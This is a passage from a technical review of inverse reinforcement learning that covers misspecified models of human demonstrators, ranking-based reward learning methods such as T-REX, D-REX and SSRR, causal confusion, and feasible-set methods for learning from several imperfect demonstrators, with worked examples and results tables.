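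The constant c comes from an assumption called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, if raising part of the reward has started to make an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate improves. Even a simple navigation task can violate this assumption, as Hong and colleagues show. They also assume that unlimited data would identify the reward uniquely, which excludes the ambiguity from potential shaping.

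They prove that when a person's discount factor differs from the model's, D is at most proportional to the difference. This limit can be very loose. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, it is about 3.6, which would allow the model to give a probability of less than 3% to an action the person almost always takes.

Hong and colleagues tested how the accuracy of a model of human behaviour affects the inferred reward, using simulations and data from 10 people who played *Lunar Lander*, a game where players steer a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown reward was the position of the pad. The players often misjudged gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. The researchers combined the players' data into one cloned policy, which they treated as true human behaviour, and gave the learner a series of models between near-optimal play and this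 policy. As the models approached the human policy, the error in the inferred position fell steadily.

This shows that the learner can cope with a realistic bias when its model moves closer to the correct one. The researchers guaranteed this by mixing the correct answer into the model. In practice, someone who adds one known bias to a model may leave out another that offsets it.

### Which errors are harmless

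Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors in a learner's model of the demonstrator are harmless. They assume the learner has unlimited data and finds a reward under which its model predicts the observed policy. They then compare this reward with the true one using two tests. The weaker test is whether both rewards have the same optimal policies. The stronger test is whether they rank all policies in the same order, which matters if the best policy is unavailable and an engineer has to choose among the rest.

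| Learner's model | Harmless errors if only the optimal policies matter | Harmless errors if the full ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if the person takes every action sometimes and the optimal ones most often | Only a wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Only a wrong weight on entropy |

The Boltzmann row shows that tolerance of noise has a limit. In the corridor, going right 51% of the time was enough to meet its condition for finding the best policy. Alice doesn't meet that condition at the junction, where she turns off every time.

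The condition is necessary as well as sufficient. If a person's way of choosing violates it under some reward, a Boltzmann learner will sometimes infer a reward with the wrong optimal policies, however much data it has.

The optimality model is the most fragile. Even when the person is optimal, the learner is guaranteed to find the right set of optimal policies only if the person uses every optimal action. Someone who always takes the same one of two equally good routes makes the other look worse.

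The maximum-causal-entropy model falls between the other two. Its agents receive a bonus for randomness, so they may prefer a worse action that leads to more choices. Suppose one door leads to a prize of 1 and another to a room with ten buttons, each worth 0.5. With no discounting and an entropy weight of 1, the room has a value of 0.5 + log(10), or about 2.8, and the agent chooses it 86% of the time. A Boltzmann learner would wrongly infer that the room has the better prize.

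### Assuming the wrong discount factor

None of the three models is robust to an error in the discount factor or in the transition probabilities. Skalse and Abate prove this for any model in which rewards that differ only by shaping produce the same behaviour, except in environments where actions have no effect on what happens next. They find the result surprising, since researchers often choose the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

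A learner that assumes the wrong discount factor γ can infer the wrong reward. Suppose a person with γ = 0.5 takes a reward of 5 now instead of a reward of 8 three steps away, which is worth only 8 × 0.125 = 1 to them. A learner that assumes γ = 0.9 mistakes this impatience for a lack of interest and infers that the later reward must be less than 5/0.729, or about 6.9. A robot with γ = 0.9 that acted on this inference might also take the 5, although waiting is better because 8 × 0.729 = 5.8.

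The inferred reward may include shaping terms that cancel only at γ = 0.9, so using it with the person's true discount factor doesn't solve the problem.

The theorem requires exactly the same optimal policies, so it doesn't settle whether a small error in γ does only a little harm. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate's follow-up, found that a small error can do more than a little harm, contrary to what they had expected.

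This result is compatible with the limit that Hong and colleagues proved because the two consider different sets of rewards. Hong and colleagues assume a reward with a few unknown numbers that the data can identify. Skalse and Abate allow any reward, including those with enormous shaping terms. They acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards can make a wrong discount factor harmless. For example, if only a single transition can have a reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best. A wrong discount factor is therefore less risky than the general theorem suggests when an engineer knows that the reward depends on a few simple features.

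### Tests on people

Most of these experiments use simulated people because researchers can't directly observe a real person's reward. Chan and colleagues explain that researchers could ask people what they want, but the answers may be biased too. Recent studies have mostly modelled particular limits of human judgement. For instance, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer biases in what a person pays attention to.

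*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) takes a simpler approach for systems that infer a reward from people's choices between two AI outputs. It uses a lower β for comparisons where bias is likely, so that those choices count for less. This should help when other comparisons are more reliable. But if people favour the worse output in every comparison of a certain kind, a lower β only weakens the wrong conclusion, because the system still infers that the more popular output is better whenever β is positive.

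*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent test on human behaviour. It uses recordings of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. Standard IRL assumes that people plan over the whole task. The paper's method instead learns several policies that share one reward but add it up over different numbers of steps, from 2 to 10 in the crossing game. A separate network then estimates how much weight to give each policy in each situation.

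The table shows how often each method's most likely action matched the person's, in episodes that the researchers had kept out of training.

| Method | Crossing | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial IRL | 54.9% | 62.9% |
| One fixed planning depth | 61.0% | 65.4% |
| Depth varies between episodes | 61.7% | 67.5% |
| Depth varies with the situation | 64.7% | 71.8% |
| Behavioural cloning | 68.9% | 79.4% |

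Limiting how far ahead the model plans improved its predictions, and letting the limit vary improved them further. This agrees with the Google Maps study, where planning ten steps ahead worked slightly better than planning over the whole route. But behavioral cloning made the best predictions without inferring any reward, so accurate predictions are not evidence that an inferred reward is correct.

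The inferred rewards also changed less than the predictions did. The new method's rewards had a correlation with those from standard IRL of about 0.75 for crossing and 0.86 for driving. When the researchers retrained either method from a different random start, the correlation between its old and new rewards was 0.80 to 0.85 for crossing and 0.83 to 0.88 for driving. Replacing the model of human planning therefore changed the rewards at most slightly more than retraining did. This agreement between the methods could mean that the standard assumption does little harm in these games, or that both methods share the same error.

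Kim and colleagues also looked for links between the inferred planning depth and answers to personality questionnaires. In the crossing game, people whose depth varied less reported more anxiety, but the link was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for game scores. In the driving game, more impulsive people showed a larger change in depth near other cars, although the estimates of that change varied considerably between training runs. As a more direct check, the researchers propose putting the same people under time pressure to see whether the inferred depth falls.

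## Ranked demonstrations and failed attempts

A learner can outperform everyone it watches if it knows which of their attempts were better. The difference between a poor attempt and a slightly better one shows how to improve, and an RL program can continue improving in the same way. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, a method based on this idea. T-REX looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, whereas most IRL methods look for one that makes the demonstrations nearly optimal.

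### How T-REX works

1. Someone ranks a set of demonstrations from worst to best. The method needs the states, such as screen images, but not the actions or the scores.
2. A neural network learns to give each state a reward, so that the better trajectory in each pair has the higher total.
3. An RL algorithm trains a policy on the network's rewards.

Let r(A) and r(B) be the total rewards that the network gives to trajectories A and B. The model's probability that B is better is:

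P(B better than A) = exp(r(B)) / [exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))]

This is the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, applied to a choice between two trajectories. If B ranks higher, the loss for the pair is −log P(B better than A), and training reduces the sum of these losses over all pairs.

Suppose a walking robot covers 2 metres in run A and 3 metres in run B, and the reward is w per metre.

| w | Total for A | Total for B | P(B better than A) | Loss |
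|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 62% | 0.47 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 88% | 0.13 |

The loss falls as w rises, so training makes w positive. With w = 2, a 10-metre run would get a reward of 20, although neither demonstration came close to that distance. An RL program therefore tries to walk further than B. A clone of B would stop at 3 metres, and a model that matched the average of both runs would cover 2.5.

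Twelve demonstrations give only 66 pairs, which is very few for training a network on images. T-REX therefore cuts thousands of pairs of short clips from them and labels the clip from the better run as the better one. Some of these labels are wrong, but the network gets far more examples. For most Atari games, Brown and colleagues also required the clip from the better run to start no earlier than the other clip, which favours rewards that rise as the game progresses.

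### Results on robots and Atari games

For the robot tests, Brown and colleagues saved runs from RL agents early in training, kept only the worst ones and ranked them by true return. They compared T-REX with two imitation methods: BCO, a form of behavioural cloning that infers the missing actions, and GAIL, which trains a policy until a second network can't distinguish its behaviour from the demonstrations. The table shows the distance travelled by each robot, including the four-legged Ant.

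| Robot and demonstrations | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL | RL with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, worst 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 7.7 | 7.4 | 199.1 |
| HalfCheetah, worst 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 57.1 | 26.3 | 199.1 |
| Hopper, worst 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 15.9 |
| Ant, worst 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 182.2 |
| Ant, worst 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 | 182.2 |

On Hopper, T-REX came close to the best achievable distance after training on only very poor runs. On Ant, the reward it learned correlated less strongly with the true reward, and with 40 demonstrations it did much worse than the best demonstration. T-REX also received the standard penalty for effort, though this penalty alone didn't make the robots move forward.

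For each of eight Atari games, the reward network learned from 12 runs by partly trained agents, with the score and the number of lives hidden from it.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 | 356 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 | 0.3 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 | 0.3 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 | 0 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 | −21 |
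| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 | 0 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 | 370 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration on seven of the eight games. Each result is from the best of three training runs, as measured by the true score. A user without access to that score couldn't select runs this way.

A policy can score highly even when the learned reward doesn't capture the game's goal. In Q\*bert, the learned reward predicted the true score poorly, but the policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration had shown. In Pong, the learned reward favored long games without a clear winner. T-REX scored nothing in Hero, where the player must get through a maze while pursuing several objectives.

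Results were similar with demonstrations from novice human players. T-REX beat the best human demonstration on three of five games, including Video Pinball, where it scored 20,000 and the best demonstration scored 4,210. It failed on Montezuma's Revenge and Ms Pacman, which again combine mazes with competing objectives.

### Mistakes in the ranking

Brown and colleagues tested T-REX with wrong rankings on Hopper by swapping neighbouring runs in the ranked list. It still worked well with up to about 15% of the pairs in the wrong order.

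They then asked online workers to compare videos of the Atari runs, and took the most common of six answers for each pair. These labels were right for 59% of pairs in Enduro and up to 88% in Breakout. T-REX still beat the best demonstration on five of the eight games. The share of wrong labels alone doesn't predict how much the score drops. T-REX's score fell from 587 to 0.03 in Enduro, but rose slightly in Beam Rider, where only 63% of the labels were right.

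As with biased demonstrators, more data doesn't help if the mistakes are systematic, for example if most viewers prefer spectacular play to effective play.

### Why a ranking adds information

A follow-up paper, *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), uses an example with three actions to show what a perfect demonstration leaves out. The expert always takes the first action, so an IRL program may infer that the other two are equally bad, even though one is far worse. If the first action then stops working, the program has no basis for choosing between the other two. A ranking of all three would show which of them is better.

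A strict ranking also rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward gives every trajectory the same total. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves that comparisons between all trajectories narrow the possible rewards further than optimal demonstrations do. Some ambiguity remains, because potential shaping doesn't change the ranking of complete trajectories from the same start.

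The learner can beat the demonstrator even if the learned reward is imperfect. If the learned reward is wrong by at most e in any state, and RL finds the best policy for it, that policy's true return is within 2e/(1 − γ) of the optimum, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and e = 0.01, this is 2, so the learner is certain to beat any demonstrator who falls short of the optimum by more than 2. For a given error in the reward, a poor demonstrator is easier to beat than a good one, but poor demonstrations may make the error larger. Brown and colleagues prove a slightly more conservative version of this bound, which also allows for RL that doesn't find the best policy.

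### D-REX: making a ranking by adding noise

People can't always rank demonstrations. The follow-up's method, D-REX, creates its own ranking:

1. Train a policy on the demonstrations by behavioural cloning.
2. Run the clone many times, replacing a different share of its actions with random ones each time.
3. Label runs with less noise as better than runs with more noise.
4. Train a reward network on these labels, as in T-REX, and run RL on the result.

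In the corridor, random behaviour becomes useful once it is labelled as worse than the demonstrator's. Coin flips take 12 steps on average to reach the goal, while a clone of the demonstrator with β = 10 takes about 4.3. If the learner knows that the coin-flip runs are worse and considers only the number of steps, it gives each step a negative reward. An RL program that optimises this reward takes the three-step route and beats the demonstrator. The missing information comes from the assumption behind the label, which is that the demonstrator does better than chance.

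The same comparison works with many features. As noise increases, a feature is probably bad if it becomes more common, good if it becomes rarer, and irrelevant if it stays equally common.

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX with one demonstration for each of two robots and ten for each of seven Atari games. D-REX beat the best demonstration on eight of the nine tasks. On HalfCheetah it earned 973, compared with 188 for the demonstration. On Hopper it earned 2,072, more than the demonstration but less than GAIL's 2,700. These results, like those for T-REX, are from the best of three training runs.

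To check whether the network had merely learned to reward survival, they also trained an agent that received +1 for every time step.

| Game | Best demonstration | D-REX | +1 per time step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,584 |
| Breakout | 59 | 95 | 69 |
| Enduro | 134 | 248 | 0 |
| Pong | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,544 | 17,074 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,123 | 624 |

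Agents trained on the survival bonus alone beat the best demonstration on three games, so survival may account for much of D-REX's gain there. Survival can't explain D-REX's results on Enduro or Seaquest, where an agent can survive indefinitely by doing nothing.

On Atari, D-REX also relied on the researchers knowing that inaction is bad in these games. The agent sometimes sat at the start screen and collected small rewards for staying alive, so they added four runs in which the player does nothing and ranked them last.

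### When noise doesn't make behaviour worse

D-REX's labels are wrong if adding noise improves the demonstrator. Suppose an agent in the corridor goes left, away from the goal, 90% of the time. Random actions help it reach the goal sooner, but D-REX labels those quicker runs as worse. The learner then infers a positive reward for each step and avoids the goal. If the demonstrator already acts at random, adding noise doesn't change its behavior, so the labels carry no information.

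In *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues raise this problem for datasets that include random or malicious demonstrations. Their method instead uses a reliable ranking of a few demonstrations to learn how much weight to give each action in the rest.

Even when noise always worsens performance, the size of the drop varies. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay prove in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) that, with three runs at different noise levels, the D-REX loss puts the middle run's total reward halfway between the other two, whether the middle run has 1% noise or 50%. But in ten simulated tasks, they found that performance falls along an S-shaped curve as noise increases, and that the curve differs from task to task.

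The SSRR method first uses adversarial IRL to get a rough reward and a policy. It then uses the rough reward to score noisy runs of the policy, fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, and trains a new reward to match the curve.

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX | SSRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 |
| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 |

For both methods, the researchers trained five reward networks and kept the one that correlated best with the true reward, so the scores are again optimistic. The starting policy also mattered. On Hopper, the D-REX reward's correlation with the true reward was about zero when the noisy runs came from a clone, and 0.80 when they came from adversarial IRL.

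Chen and colleagues also taught a real robot arm a table-tennis stroke from five mediocre demonstrations. The arm succeeded on 75% of its strokes, and those strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2021), in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration*, describe a further problem with random noise. Its effect depends on whether it occurs at a critical moment, and noisy runs may not cover the whole range of bad behaviour.

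### Watching a learner improve

A learner's attempts can be ranked without labels because later attempts are usually better. Brown and colleagues reran T-REX on the robot tasks, ranking the demonstrations by the order in which the agent had produced them. With 24 HalfCheetah runs, the policy travelled a distance of 154.7, compared with 143.4 when the researchers ranked the runs by true return. With nine Hopper runs, it travelled 10.7 instead of 15.1, which was still well beyond the best demonstration.

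Other methods use the way the policy changes, as well as the order of the demonstrations. *Learning from a Learner* (Jacq, Geist and colleagues, 2019) assumes that at each stage the learner evaluates its current policy and then shifts towards the actions with higher Q-values. If an agent chooses between left and right at random at one stage and favours right at the next, the observer can infer that going right had the higher Q-value under the random policy.

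Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, drop the assumption that every change is an improvement and assume instead that the learner adjusts its policy in the direction that raises its expected return fastest. Suppose an agent has two buttons and presses the right one with probability 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). When θ = 0, it presses each button half the time, and the slope of its expected reward is a quarter of the difference between the two rewards. If one update with a learning rate of 1 moves θ to 0.5, so that the agent presses the right button 62% of the time, the right button's reward must be 2 higher than the left's.

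An observer who doesn't know the learning rate can't tell a small reward with a high rate from a large reward with a low one. This is the same problem as separating β from the size of the reward, and here too the observer can still tell which button the learner prefers. With real data, the method clones the learner's policy at each stage, then finds the reward weights and learning rates that best explain the changes.

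In a grid with five kinds of area, Ramponi and colleagues' method recovered the rewards of four types of learner, including a Q-learner that didn't follow the assumed rule. Jacq and colleagues' method failed on one of the four. On simulated robots, Ramponi and colleagues' method found useful rewards for Hopper and for Reacher, an arm that moves to a target. T-REX, with runs ranked by time, succeeded on Hopper but failed on Reacher. Ramponi and colleagues' method had an advantage in these comparisons because it built its reward from a few relevant features chosen by the researchers, while the other two had to train neural networks.

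These methods can learn from agents whose policies change over time, which Ramachandran and Amir had to exclude. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies the problem under weaker assumptions. The observer updates its estimate after each action, and assumes either that the learner's average regret shrinks towards zero or that its policy approaches a Boltzmann-rational one.

### Demonstrations marked as failures

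A failure label is a ranking with only two levels. In the chess example, the learner would know from the label that the player didn't want to lose.

In 2016, Shiarlis and colleagues extended maximum-causal-entropy IRL to use demonstrations labelled as successes or failures. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains that their version still matches the feature totals of the successful demonstrations, but also favours policies whose totals differ from those of the failures. It concentrates on the successes first and brings in the failures later. Someone must label each demonstration and choose the features in advance.

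Failed attempts usually contain many good steps. A robot may carry a cup across a room and then drop it at the table. A learner that avoided everything in the failed run would also avoid crossing the room. Pairwise comparison reduces this problem because features with equal totals in both runs cancel out. If a successful run includes the same crossing, only the drop affects the loss.

A learner can also infer a goal from several attempts that all failed to reach it. Brown and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Grollman and Billard, that learns from people who try a task and never succeed. Someone first has to sort the attempts into those that overshoot the goal and those that undershoot it, so that the learner can infer that the goal lies between them.

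### Rewards that only correlate with rank

A reward network can learn anything that helps it predict the ranking, even if it doesn't matter to the person who ranked the runs. Suppose the walking robot also swings its arm once in run A and twice in run B. Run B then has one more metre and one more swing than A, so training raises the weights on metres and swings equally fast. With both weights at 1, A earns 3 and B earns 5, which is the right order. But a robot that stands still and swings its arm ten times earns 10, twice as much as B.

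This problem is called *causal confusion*. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied it in three simulated tasks. They produced runs by adding varying amounts of noise to an expert policy, much as D-REX does with a clone, and labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward.

| Task | Accuracy on new pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
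|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned rewards ranked runs like those in the data very accurately, but RL found other behaviour that they scored too highly. They gave the failed policies higher total reward than the policies trained on the true reward, so poor optimisation didn't cause the failures. The reaching arm folded up and spun quickly, because fast movement was slightly correlated with success in the data. In the feeding task, most runs had approached the mouth from the front, and the network learned to reward moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

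Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- **Irrelevant inputs.** Removing joint angles and speeds from the network's input greatly improved the reaching policy. It didn't help with feeding, where the network had misused a relevant input, the position of the spoon.
- **Noisy labels.** Errors in the preferences made the policies much worse, sometimes without lowering accuracy on new pairs.
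- **Missing inputs.** When the network couldn't see the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. Success fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. An RL program trained on the true reward succeeded 99% of the time without seeing the food either.

More data and larger networks didn't solve the scratching task. Performance improved sharply when the researchers gave the network an input indicating whether the robot had just completed a scratch. Penalising the policy for leaving the training data, a remedy similar to pessimism, made performance worse.

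The gains of T-REX and D-REX still stand, because Brown and colleagues measured them with the true scores. But these results show that a user can't judge a learned reward by how well it predicts rankings. A better test is to train a policy, watch what it does and add its runs to the ranking. If someone ranks the arm-swinging robot below A and B, the network has to lower its weight on swings. Tien and colleagues suggest that collecting new preferences this way may help, but it can't supply an input that the network lacks.

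### Ranking methods in 2025 and 2026

*TROFI* (2025) applies T-REX to offline RL, where the logged data may have no rewards. A person ranks a small part of the data, and a reward network trained on that part can then assign rewards to the rest.

People can rate each run separately, for example as bad, neutral or good, instead of comparing runs. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) use such ratings in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*. On simulated robots, their method matched or beat earlier methods based on ratings or preferences.

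*Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings* (2025) describes a feedback loop in one way of combining rankings with ordinary demonstrations. The more reward the network already gives a demonstration, the more strongly training raises that reward, so accidental differences at the start can grow into large differences in the learned reward.

In robotics, researchers now train reward models that work across many tasks. *Robometer* (2026) learns from comparisons between trajectories and can pick out useful clips from a large collection of robot recordings. Policies trained on its selections succeeded 4.5 times as often, on average, as those trained on the best alternative method's selections. The other methods also found clips of the right task, but more of their clips showed failed or clumsy attempts.

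Many of these models also estimate progress within a single attempt. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a signal at the end of an attempt shows only whether the robot finished the task, while a progress reward can show whether it is advancing, stuck or undoing earlier work.

The model in *Event2Reward* (2026) ranked successful robot runs above failed ones in 95% of pairs, averaged over ten tasks, although its choice changed in about 7% of pairs when the two runs swapped places in the input. Like Tien and colleagues, *Event2Reward* cautions that ranking whole runs accurately does not ensure good rewards for individual steps, and an RL program needs those rewards during training.

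## Several imperfect demonstrators and no expert

Ranking demonstrators helps little when they are equally skilled at different parts of a task. Suppose every delivery in a town passes through one of two junctions, half through each. At each junction, a courier can take the main road or a better shortcut. Carla knows only the first shortcut and Dan knows only the second, so each takes the main road at the other junction. The couriers are equally good overall, but neither demonstrates the whole job well.

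In their pooled trips, the couriers take each road half the time at each junction. This looks like random choice, so the maximum-entropy method infers that the couriers have no preference. With twenty couriers who each know a different one of twenty shortcuts, 95% of the trips through each junction take the main road, and the method infers that main roads are better. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) proves that the policy learned from pooled data earns only the average of the demonstrators' returns.

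In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask whether a learner can recover the right reward from several imperfect demonstrators and no expert. Their method treats each demonstrator separately and looks for rewards under which none of them does too badly.

### Keeping every reward that fits

The method builds on work that doesn't choose a single reward at the start. Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, study the whole feasible reward set. For an optimal demonstrator, they show that it contains exactly the rewards of the form

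R(s, a) = V(s) − γE[V(s′)] − ζ(s, a)

V can be any function of the state, as it was for the coin flipper. The new term, ζ (zeta), measures how much worse an action is than the ones the demonstrator takes. It is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be zero or any positive number for the others.

For an agent that always goes right in the corridor, the true values of ζ for going left are the gaps between the Q-values, but any other non-negative values would explain its behaviour equally well.

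Keeping the whole set lets the learner put off choosing a reward until more evidence is available. It can also make the result less sensitive to errors. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that small errors in the estimated transition probabilities change the set only slightly, provided that the learner knows which actions the expert takes and limits only the reward's maximum size.

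Common restrictions on the reward can remove this stability. Suppose an expert pulls lever A, which turns on a green light 51% of the time and a red light otherwise. Lever B gives each colour half the time. If the reward depends only on the colour, the expert can't prefer red. But a learner that estimates lever A's chance of green as 49% concludes that the expert can't prefer green. If the reward can also depend on the lever, the expert may like lever A itself, whatever the colour, and the small error does little harm.

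### Turning each demonstrator into a constraint

Kim and colleagues assume that someone can declare, for each demonstrator, a number ε such that the demonstrator's return is at most ε below the best possible. The learner then keeps a reward only if every demonstrator meets their limit under it:

best return under R − demonstrator's return under R ≤ ε

The difference between an alternative policy's return and the demonstrator's is a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the condition is a set of linear constraints, one for each alternative policy. A standard linear program can handle all of them by using the Bellman equation instead of listing every policy. Each demonstrator defines a set of acceptable rewards, and the learner keeps the intersection of these sets.

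The size of ε has no meaning unless the rewards have a fixed scale, so Kim and colleagues require rewards that are non-negative and add up to 1. In the courier example, suppose the true reward is 0.5 for each shortcut and 0 for each main road. The best policy earns 0.5 per trip. Carla and Dan each earn 0.25, so ε is 0.25 for both.

| Possible reward | Carla's shortfall | Dan's shortfall | Result |
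|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each shortcut (true) | 0.25 | 0.25 | stays |
| 0.5 for the first main road and the second shortcut | 0.5 | 0 | Carla's limit excludes it |
| 0.5 for the first shortcut and the second main road | 0 | 0.5 | Dan's limit excludes it |
| 0.5 for each main road | 0.25 | 0.25 | stays |
| 0.25 for every road | 0 | 0 | stays |

Carla and Dan exclude different wrong rewards, although neither is good at the whole job. Adding a demonstrator either shrinks the set of remaining rewards or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues prove that the set shrinks exactly when, under some reward in it, the new demonstrator's return would be more than ε below the best return, so a second courier who drives exactly like Carla and has the same ε would not exclude any more rewards.

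These guarantees assume that every declared ε is correct. If one is too small, it can exclude the right reward, no matter how many good demonstrators the learner adds.

### Two recovery theorems

Two wrong rewards remain in the table, and one is the exact opposite of the true reward. Kim and colleagues measure this error by how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the worst reward in the set. In the courier example, the gap is 0.5, because the optimal policy gets no reward when only main roads give reward.

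Their first theorem limits the gap when the demonstrators are close to optimal. For any weighted mixture of the demonstrators, the gap is at most the mixture's average ε plus the difference between how the mixture and the optimal policy distribute their time over states and actions. This limit can be small only if at least one demonstrator has a small ε.

The second theorem requires coverage, meaning that for every badly wrong reward, some demonstrator reveals the error. It doesn't explicitly require a nearly optimal demonstrator. The demonstrator that reveals the error must already be close to the declared limit under some correct reward, and changing to the wrong reward must increase the optimal policy's lead enough to push the demonstrator past that limit. If such a demonstrator exists for every reward that puts the optimal policy more than δ below the best return, the gap is at most δ.

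This condition is hard to meet. Consider a reward that is positive for an action the optimal policy never takes and zero for everything else. The optimal policy gets a return of zero, the lowest possible, so no demonstrator can do worse and none can reveal the error in the required way. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a gap smaller than the highest return available from such a reward, which is already 0.5 in the courier example.

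More demonstrators of the same kind can't remove all the wrong rewards. One such reward can be made by taking a constant reward and shifting a small amount towards an action that the optimal policy never takes. No demonstrator can then lose more than the amount shifted, so if every ε is above zero, a small enough shift satisfies every constraint. But the best policy for the new reward takes the wrong action. Coverage can considerably narrow the set of rewards that satisfy the constraints, but the learner needs something else to choose the right one.

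### Choosing a reward from the set

Kim and colleagues add a *baseline*, a policy known to be much worse than the demonstrators. The learner then picks the reward in the feasible set for which the demonstrators' average return exceeds the baseline's by the most.

Suppose the baseline always takes the main road. Under the true reward, the couriers average 0.25 and the baseline earns 0, so the couriers lead by 0.25. Their lead is 0 under the constant reward and −0.25 under the opposite reward. The learner picks the true reward because it gives the couriers the largest lead of any reward in the set.

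This result depends on both couriers. With Carla alone, the learner would pick a reward of 1 for the first shortcut and 0 for every other road. Dan's limit rules out that reward because Dan never takes the first shortcut and would fall 0.5 short.

The choice of baseline also matters. Kim and colleagues suggest a uniformly random policy when no natural baseline is available. This fails in the courier example because Carla and Dan together take each road as often as the random policy does. Every reward therefore gives them the same average return as the baseline, so all the rewards in the set tie.

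Two further constraints can narrow the set of possible rewards. The first requires actions that no demonstrator takes to be worse than the best action by a fixed margin. It has no effect here because, between them, the couriers take all four roads. The second specifies how much better one demonstrator is than another, which excludes constant rewards but can't separate two equally good couriers.

In practice, ε may be unknown. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with a large value and lowering it while checking performance on validation data, but this requires some other way to measure performance. They list better methods for choosing ε as future work.

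The learner doesn't always need the exact value of ε. With the main-road baseline, it picks a reward that favours both shortcuts for any shared ε above 0 and below 0.5. Below 0.25, the limits exclude the true reward, but the learner still picks one with the same best policy. At 0, the only rewards left make the roads at each junction equally good, and from 0.5 upwards the learner may pick a reward that favours only one shortcut.

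### Twenty portals on a grid

Kim and colleagues tested the method on 20 × 20 grids with 20 portals. An agent can walk in four directions, or use a separate action to jump from a portal's entrance to its exit. A demonstrator who doesn't know about a portal walks as if it weren't there.

In one test, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to an optimal demonstrator who knew all 20. In the other test, each demonstrator knew a different single portal. The learner saw 100 trajectories of 40 steps from each demonstrator. The table shows how far the optimal policy fell short under the inferred reward, averaged over 20 random maps, so lower is better.

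| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 demonstrator | With 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Pooled maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Pooled maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

The last two rows show the courier problem on a larger scale. For any given portal, nineteen of the twenty demonstrators ignore it, so adding demonstrators barely helps the pooled method. The feasible-set method improves greatly, even though no demonstrator becomes more skilled. It uses an ε of 0.1 for every demonstrator in both tests.

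A weakness of this measure is that a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0, though the baseline rule steers the learner away from constant rewards. A more direct test would be to measure how well an agent performs when it optimises the inferred reward, but the researchers didn't report this.

### A test with a language model

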